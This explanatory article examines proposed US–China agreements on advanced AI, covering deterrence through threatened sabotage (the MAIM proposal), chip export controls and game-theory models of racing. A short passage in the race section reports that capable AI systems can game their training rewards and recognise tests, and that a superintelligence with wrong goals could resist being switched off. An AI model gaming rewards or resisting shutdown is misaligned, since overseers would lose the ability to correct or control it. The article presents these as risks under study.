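# US–China agreements on advanced AI: deterrence, negotiated deals and the role of chips

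## Background: deterrence, deals and the chip supply

US–China agreements on advanced AI would limit how far and how fast the two countries develop the most powerful AI systems. Most of these agreements are still only proposals. Nearly all the companies that build such systems are American or Chinese. A limit that binds only one country leaves the other free to go ahead.

The two governments could reach such limits in two broad ways. Each could threaten to disable the other's most dangerous projects, or they could bargain as they do over trade, accepting limits on AI in return for chips, tariff cuts or minerals. The specialised chips used to train and run AI systems matter to both approaches. American firms design the best ones, and the US government decides which of them Chinese companies may buy. If China learns to do without American chips, the United States will have less influence over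 it by offering or withholding them.

### Superintelligence and the fear of a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, would far exceed human ability in nearly every domain of strategic importance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

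A small lead could matter a great deal because AI can do AI research. If one company's systems became good enough to write its code, plan its experiments and interpret the results, they would speed up work on the next generation of systems, which would do the same work better, and the cycle would repeat. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Similar cycles could occur in hardware, with AI improving the design of chips and the factories that make them.

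If two laboratories are six months apart and the leader's systems reach a level at which research goes ten times faster, the leader will do five years of research at the old pace before its rival reaches that level. The rival will still be six months behind, but the gap in ability will have become far larger. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

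The calculation leaves out several constraints. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Experiments also need chips, so a laboratory with ten times as many artificial researchers but the same number of chips will not move ten times faster.

At the end of 2026, the leading AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by several months. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap is wider in some skills. When the American and British governments tested cyberattack ability in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3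 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model.

Governments fear that a victorious rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could stop it from achieving its aims. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and argues that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quick to launch its own weapons.

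American politicians talk about AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government and are not aiming at AGI, though the military and security agencies have their own uses for it. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. But Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), argued that what counts is whether one government believes the other is ahead. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, he wrote, they might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

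The other fear is that nobody would control the winning system. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about a system's goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour and today's leading systems can often recognise a test. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to picture and still be likely. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses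 none.

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials now express concern about AI's risks. A government that fears only its rival has a reason to speed up AI development, but one that also fears losing control of AI would rather slow down if its rival does too. It therefore needs a way to make sure that the rival slows down.

### "Super Intelligence" in official texts

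Since September 2026, American official documents have used almost the same word for something much broader. At the end of that month, Trump ordered every executive department and agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its letters, reports, websites and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which is taken from the existing legal definition of AI. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, including an email spam filter.

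The meaning of "super intelligence" could still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December, after that deadline had passed, Giella reported only the borrowed definition and found agencies still mixing the two terms, sometimes on the same web page.

The difference matters most for talks with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the same body a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views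 on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue is about AI in general, and neither government has described it as a negotiation over superintelligence.

### Deterrence, escalation and trade-style deals

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. Suppose a government values a forbidden AI project at 10 if nobody interferes, and expects to lose 40 if its rival responds. At a one-in-five chance of a response, the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40). Above that chance, the government does better to hold back. A threat can therefore deter without being certain, but it must be believable, and the rival must notice the project in time to act. MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) is a proposed standoff built on this logic, in which each power holds back because a rival would sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

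Threats carry a risk of escalation, in which each response is more severe than the last. If one country disabled a data centre with a cyberattack, for example, the other might attack the power grid in return, and missile strikes could follow. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that a government might run that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. Misjudgement is also easier with AI than with missiles, because AI capability can't be counted from satellite photographs and tests of it are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same situation and each conclude that it would win.

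In a trade-style deal, each side accepts limits or gives something up in exchange for concrete benefits such as chips, tariff cuts or minerals. Each government has reason to sign only if the offer is better than what it expects to get if talks fail. The two sides can want different things. If Beijing cares more about AI in factories than about reaching AGI first, it might ask for little more than chips that run ordinary models in return for giving up the very largest training projects. This trade is difficult for Washington because chips good enough to run a factory's AI can also run AI that does AI research.

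In practice, deterrence and negotiated deals overlap. For example, the United States could agree to sell China a fixed number of advanced chips each year in return for China keeping its training projects below a certain size and admitting inspectors. If the inspectors found a project above the limit, the shipments would stop. The deal depends on that threat, because without it China could take the chips and break the limit.

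A US threat to disable any Chinese data centre that is training a superintelligence would give Beijing a reason to stop only if Beijing believed that stopping would end the danger. Washington would therefore have to set out the terms of a deal, including what would satisfy it and how China could prove compliance. Stopping chip shipments as a penalty would do Beijing little harm if Chinese factories made enough chips as good as the American ones.

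### The chip supply chain

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes mainly from specialised chips, and no country makes the best of them alone.

Engineers use specialised software to lay out a circuit of many billions of transistors, then send the design files to a factory. The factory's tools deposit thin layers of material on a disc of silicon, project the circuit pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern and check for faults. Chipmakers rely on extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that produce it. Fabrication involves running hundreds of these steps in order with very few errors. This takes years of practice, so a country that buys the tools does not immediately get good chips.

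A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. Manufacturers therefore mount high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. This memory consists of stacked chips with a very large number of connections. A shortage of it can delay the production of AI chips even when there are plenty of processors.

Operators then install the chips in data centres, which provide the power and cooling needed for thousands of chips to work together as one machine. Cloud companies rent out their chips over the internet to users anywhere, so a Chinese developer can train a model on American chips in a third country without any chip entering China.

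| Step | Leading firms | Governments with the most control | Chinese firms at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Naura, AMEC |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; United States, through its tools and designs | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
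| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The host country; United States, through chip licences | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |
| Remote rental | Cloud companies in many countries | The host country; United States, through licence conditions | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |

Export controls require a government licence to sell chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing to a foreign buyer. The government can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. American officials usually set a performance threshold above which a chip needs a licence for China, and they keep a list of companies that face stricter rules. Thresholds encourage chipmakers to design chips that stay below them. Nvidia built the H20 to meet earlier limits, but in April 2025 the US government blocked its sale to China for a time.

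Washington also claims authority over many products made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict what a Taiwanese factory ships to a Chinese customer. It imposed the first sweeping controls of this kind in October 2022. The controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands, against their will in Triolo's account, because both make tools that China cannot easily get elsewhere.

Chips are easier to control than most of what goes into AI. They are physical objects that few factories can make, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them at almost no cost. People disagree about how much the controls achieve. Triolo, a critic, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite them. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute.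 Both observations can be true, because controls can slow a developer without stopping it.

Controls also hurt the country that imposes them. Triolo puts the damage to chip and tool companies, many of them American or from allied countries, at hundreds of billions of dollars. China responded with its own restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need to make electric vehicles and many other products. China can therefore also threaten to withhold supplies in any negotiation.

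The controls also give China a reason to develop the missing steps in the chip supply chain at home, and Huawei is trying to reproduce the whole chain there. Chip dependence is how much a country's AI progress would suffer if the other country cut off its access to chips, including chips it rents abroad. As Chinese firms master more of the steps, China becomes less dependent, and Beijing would give up less for access to American chips.

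## The argument that threats of sabotage will restrain both countries

The United States can withhold chips only from a country that wants to buy them. A threat to disable data centres would still matter if China made all its own chips, because the chips would sit in large buildings that need a great deal of power and cooling. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put such threats at the centre of a plan called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

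### What MAIM predicts and what it recommends

The argument starts from the two fears that drive a race. A rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it might lose control of its system, which would endanger even its allies. Other governments would see either as a threat to their survival, and promises would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence peacefully.

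Rivals also have the means to act. Training a leading model requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A complete supply chain inside China would make it less vulnerable to such a block, but its data centres would still be exposed.

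From this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would disable a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and that each state, knowing this, would hold back. The possible responses escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and then to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would normally start with the milder ones, to give its rival time to stop. The clearest trigger would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. This is the activity most likely to set off an intelligence explosion.

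MAIM's full name, mutual assured AI malfunction, echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return. Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before the danger arrives, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, considers this difference a defect. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to launch one.

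Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommended the standoff, with changes to make it safer. Governments would discuss which projects they found intolerable, explain how their responses would escalate, allow inspections of each other's projects, and avoid hardening their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original plan didn't clearly separate its prediction from its recommendation. One of MAIM's defenders conceded in the comments that the plan could have been clearer. He said that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today, and that states should work to keep them vulnerable as the technology changes.

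This advice is unusual because governments would have to leave valuable property exposed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes measures that a supporter of MAIM might favour. New data centres would be built in remote places, away from military bases and towns, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. AI companies would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it through cyberattacks has less reason to use missiles.

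A person can accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. Delaney compares three futures: a nuclear war that escalates from sabotage, a negotiated joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks developers have almost no hope of controlling superintelligence without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. But if they thought that control was likely and that a nuclear war could ruin the long-term future, they would want China not to sabotage American data centres.

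### A one-in-four estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the prediction into three claims and assigned a probability to each. He assumed the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage, though the logic would also work with the roles reversed.

He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. If China does expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does that, he gave a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252).

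The same estimates imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China delays the American project and Washington refuses to back down, a much worse result whose probability Delaney does not calculate. In the remaining 58% of cases, China does not expect to be disempowered, decides against sabotage or fails to cause a six-month delay. The table shows how the results change with the estimates.

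| Estimates used | China sabotages and the US backs down | China sabotages and the US does not back down | No effective sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's own | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| All three at 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| All three at 80% | 51% | 13% | 36% |
| Only China's fear changed, to 50% | 18% | 12% | 70% |
| Only China's fear changed, to 80% | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| Only China's action changed, to 50% | 21% | 14% | 65% |
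| Only China's action changed, to 80% | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Only US retreat changed, to 50% | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Only US retreat changed, to 80% | 34% | 8% | 58% |

A reader who finds each claim 80% likely should give the whole prediction only about even odds. The table also shows that a greater Chinese readiness to act is dangerous by itself. Raising that estimate to 80% makes an American retreat more likely, but it also raises the chance of a confrontation from 17% to 22%. A greater American readiness to settle does not raise the chance of a confrontation.

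Delaney's 25% figure counts only Chinese attacks that cause a delay. It leaves out the case in which Washington expects the attacks and never starts the race. He acknowledges this possibility, which would push the chance of restraint above 25%. However, his definition counts a delay of only six months, so the chance of restraint that lasts for years could be well below 25%.

### Would China expect to be disempowered?

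Beijing would probably notice an American intelligence explosion if it took months or years. Chinese intelligence services have strong reasons to follow American AI closely, and American companies are unlikely to keep them out. But spies can only report what a laboratory is doing now, and the effects of a technology that doesn't yet exist are harder to learn. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely.

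Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. They also assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. This routine work makes it likely that somebody in Beijing will have prepared options for sabotage, but a leader would still need to believe that the danger from AI was real before choosing a risky one.

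Mazarr doubts that either government will ever face such a clear danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to turn into military strength because people must test discoveries and build factories. No single moment would therefore give either country total dominance. But he accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold would change his conclusion. An intelligence explosion could be such a threshold. Mazarr's disagreement with the MAIM proposal is therefore largely about how fast AI can improve itself and how soon those improvements can be used outside the laboratory.

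China's nuclear weapons give it another reason to stay calm. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable them all, because their control systems can be cut off from outside networks. If dozens of warheads survived, an American attempt to overthrow the Chinese government would put American cities at risk.

China might also keep up by stealing its rival's models. Wildeford and Delaney point out that under current security it could very likely take a trained model's files if it wanted to. A country that is a few months behind and can steal its rival's best models has little need to attack data centres. MAIM's defenders answer that a few months' lag would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. One of them, commenting on the article, added that stealing a model is itself arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap.

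The value of a stolen model depends on chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States. If China could make enough good chips of its own, it could run many copies and use them for research. It would then have less to fear from an American lead and less reason for sabotage. Tight chip controls might increase both the fear and the reason for sabotage by closing off the peaceful way of catching up.

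### Would China act on that fear?

Deterrence usually requires a line that the other side knows not to cross. A nuclear attack would obviously cross such a line, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

An intelligence recursion looks like a clearer line, but David Abecassis describes several problems with it in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Once thousands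 of AI systems are doing research by themselves, very little time may be left to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody has published exactly what would get one shot down, and the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. If verbal warnings fail, small acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

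These examples only partly support the case for ambiguity. A power cut or an aircraft in the wrong airspace is visible when it happens, so the only doubt is about the response. With AI, a government might also be unsure whether its rival had done anything. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies this as an underestimated difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

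The proposed remedy is inspection, which a state could demand under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat applies to a forbidden project and the state can't tell whether there is one without inspectors. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something else that its rival values, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. Any government would resist such a threat as blackmail.

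Fear of nuclear war could also stop China from acting. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders could prefer the risk of American dominance, which is uncertain and still some way off, to the risk of nuclear war, which an attack on American soil would create immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja would have China begin with milder measures and escalate only if Washington pressed on.

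The mild measures might not be enough. Developers keep earlier copies of a model and can return to one if someone sabotages a training run, so MIRI expects interference to slow a project without ending it. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM's defenders talk about a few leading data centres. Both may be right about different aims, since stopping one giant training project requires far less force than crippling a national industry. If developers learn to spread that project across many sites, however, stopping it will require as much force as crippling the industry. Any Chinese action strong enough to stop it would then risk a war.

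### Would the United States back down?

Delaney expects the United States to retreat mainly because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A settlement in which both countries survived as great powers would still give the US government most of what it wants. An American president could present a slowdown as a response to the dangers of AI, without mentioning China's threats.

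Domestic politics could also make a settlement less likely. Opponents would call it a surrender to blackmail, and officials might decide that China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" with little result.

Sabotage might also fail if the United States moved AI development into hardened underground data centres or linked many smaller sites. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that combines such defences with secrecy and a promise of massive retaliation. Delaney replies that computing power is very concentrated today and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. China could catch up in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja think that starting to harden data centres in defiance of warnings would also confirm a rival's worst suspicions.

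In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the original plan, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND also asked whether sabotage would be much of a punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a government that stops its own project faces "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers an attack, because both lose the project.

A simple calculation shows the force of this objection. Suppose a successful project is worth 10 to a government and costs 3 to build. If sabotage would destroy the project and do no other harm, the government gains by going ahead whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 30%. If the rival would also impose a separate loss of 40 when it sabotages the project, the required chance rises to 86%. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis uses the standard terms for these two kinds of threat. Deterrence by denial means making an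 action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that would follow even if the action succeeded. Because sabotage alone can't guarantee failure, he expects MAIM to need punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. The threat would push that government away from a recursion and towards slower, safer methods, and make it spend money on defences that could have gone to research. These benefits are real, but smaller than the original promise that no state would try.

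The attacker might also be the country in the lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. Their judgment is consistent with Delaney's 42% chance of effective Chinese sabotage, because he counts covert action and cyberattacks that might never lead to war.

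Burdette and Demelash's framework has four main variables: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. According to the revised study, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the temptation to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

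This makes China's chip independence more worrying. While China depends on American chips, Washington can try to protect a lead by refusing to sell them. If China no longer needed those chips, a US government that believed in a lasting first-mover advantage would have fewer peaceful ways to keep its lead. Chip independence could therefore increase America's reasons for sabotage while reducing China's.

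### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes that both governments give up threats of sabotage. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The main part of the plan is to make the United States more resilient by dispersing and defending its data centres, strengthening its power grids and computer networks, and training people to cope with disruption. An attacker could then expect to gain little and to face retaliation.

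In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar. They want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, including an adversary getting new AI-enabled weapons.

Both plans reverse MAIM's advice on data centres. Burdette and Demelash also favour spreading, protecting and duplicating them, because they think targets that are hard to destroy are less likely to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic, because each side would know less about the other's progress and be less able to stop it. Hardening done in secret could look like the start of a bid for dominance, but it would be much less alarming if inspectors could still see inside.

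Resilience also does less than MAIM to limit AI. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to limit the pace of progress. It might stop a race from turning into a war, but both countries could go on racing, and defending data centres would not protect anyone from a dangerous AI system inside them. Mazarr's programme includes work on aligning and controlling AI, but neither country could make the other do the same.

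The promises would also have to be believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible if a country can't credibly commit to not dominating others. Delaney struggles to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could then no longer put effective pressure on it.

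Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, divide this problem in two. First, a penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger. Second, even if China trusted the current president, a successor might have different aims, or the same president might change once dominance was within reach. Public promises are weak protection against either problem, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States seemed to benefit.

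A stronger kind of commitment would make it hard for the United States to crush its rivals at all. Delaney suggests that developers could add a rule to their AI systems' specifications that forbids the systems from helping to overthrow foreign governments and requires them to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the US government would accept such limits. China would also need a way to confirm that the rule was in place and worked.

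Patell and Guest concede that restraint is hard to prove if everybody is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. They expect China to be less certain. It may doubt that AI can deliver such dominance, that the United States is on track to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If China gives each of these three claims a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 22%. If American assurances cut the last figure to 30%, the combined chance falls to about 11%, which might be low enough to make an attack look like a worse gamble than restraint. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for declaring trust impossible without considering how a state might build it.

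### Why the standoff may need an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. Simple versions of MAIM need no treaty, because each country can rely on its own spies and means of sabotage. Their more stable versions include agreed verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one.

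Delaney also thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification. A government that can't tell whether its rival is keeping to the limits has reason to break them first. Better intelligence would help, but each country's efforts to hide its projects from spies would also hide evidence that it was complying. An agreement could let a government prove what it was doing without revealing everything else to its rival.

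The two governments would also have to agree on what to check. Abecassis proposes drawing the line before anybody has trained a dangerous model, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories and data centres are easier to monitor than the abilities of an AI system, and their owners can't expand them quickly. Drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. He also sees promise in combining threats with inducements, such as credible assurances that both countries would share the benefits.

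A red line based on chips would be easiest to monitor while China bought its best chips from a few foreign companies, because American officials could learn a good deal from sales records. If China made its own, the United States would need access to Chinese factories or some other way to count their output, and China could ask for something in return.

China would have to accept limits as well. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Delaney expects the United States would escalate. He thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to slow down if the United States did. In his model, such an offer would make an American retreat more likely. If the chance of a retreat rose from 60% to 80%, the overall estimate would rise from 25% to 34%, and the chance that China attacked and Washington refused to back down would fall from 17%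 to 8%.

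## Game-theory models of racing and restraint

Delaney's one-in-four estimate assigns a probability to each government's decision. Game theorists instead work out what each government would choose if it wanted the best result for itself and knew that its rival did too. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. This matters because no higher authority can make the United States or China keep a deal. If holding back isn't part of an equilibrium, at least one of them has a reason to break its promise.

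Most of these models include a danger that superintelligence will escape control and harm both countries. In some, a greater danger makes both countries more careful, but in others the size of the danger makes no difference once a race has begun.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first such model. Each team can give up safety to go faster. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The model also includes enmity between teams, which at its maximum makes a rival's success as bad for a team as a disaster.

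If two teams at maximum enmity know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and ability can vary as widely as safety, each gives up half of its safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If the two hostile teams instead know each other's ability exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead gives up some safety to keep it.

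In this model, a disaster is worth 0 and a safe success is worth 1, so a team can't lose more than the prize is worth. Later researchers dropped that limit because the harm from human extinction could far exceed the benefit of winning.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. A country would break an agreement to pause even if it were sure that its rival was keeping it, so a deal needs penalties or rewards that change each side's incentives. In a trust game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects, so a deal mainly needs to assure each side that the other will pause.

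*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that nuclear weapons can involve both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Countries face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to build them, because each wants them whatever its rival does. They face a trust game when deciding whether to use them, because neither wants to strike if it is sure that the other won't.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how an AI race can stop being a prisoner's dilemma. They start with scores that a supporter of racing might give: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of the scores matters. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate a rival that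 was only slightly behind or could steal its models. A country whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe a trust game, but they accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would therefore raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) shows when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a trust game. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5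 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust game if it is smaller.

For example, let first place be worth 10, second place 2, and x be 10%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 90%, which is worth 3.2 (0.4 × 8). Restraint can therefore be stable if the shared cost is above 3.2. A smaller gap between first and second place lowers this threshold, to 1.6 if second place is worth 6.

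Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model, however large the shared harm. A country whose rival has already accelerated will suffer that harm anyway, so it does better to compete for first place.

### Why greater danger may not slow a race

The economist David Tan made that problem the centre of a model of a race already under way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first drafted in December 2025, considers the moment when a country must decide whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. The leader pays an investment cost, I, and hopes to win a prize, V. The follower gets a share S of the prize. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both countries suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

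- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Suppose the system has an 85% chance of being safe, the investment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 1.18 (1 ÷ 0.85). But the leader only breaks even if the prize is worth 2.94, because it must also cover an expected catastrophe cost of 1.5. Between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a country would deploy a system it expected to leave it worse off, because following would be even worse. If a catastrophe cost 100, the lower limit would stay at 1.18 and the upper limit would rise to 18.8.

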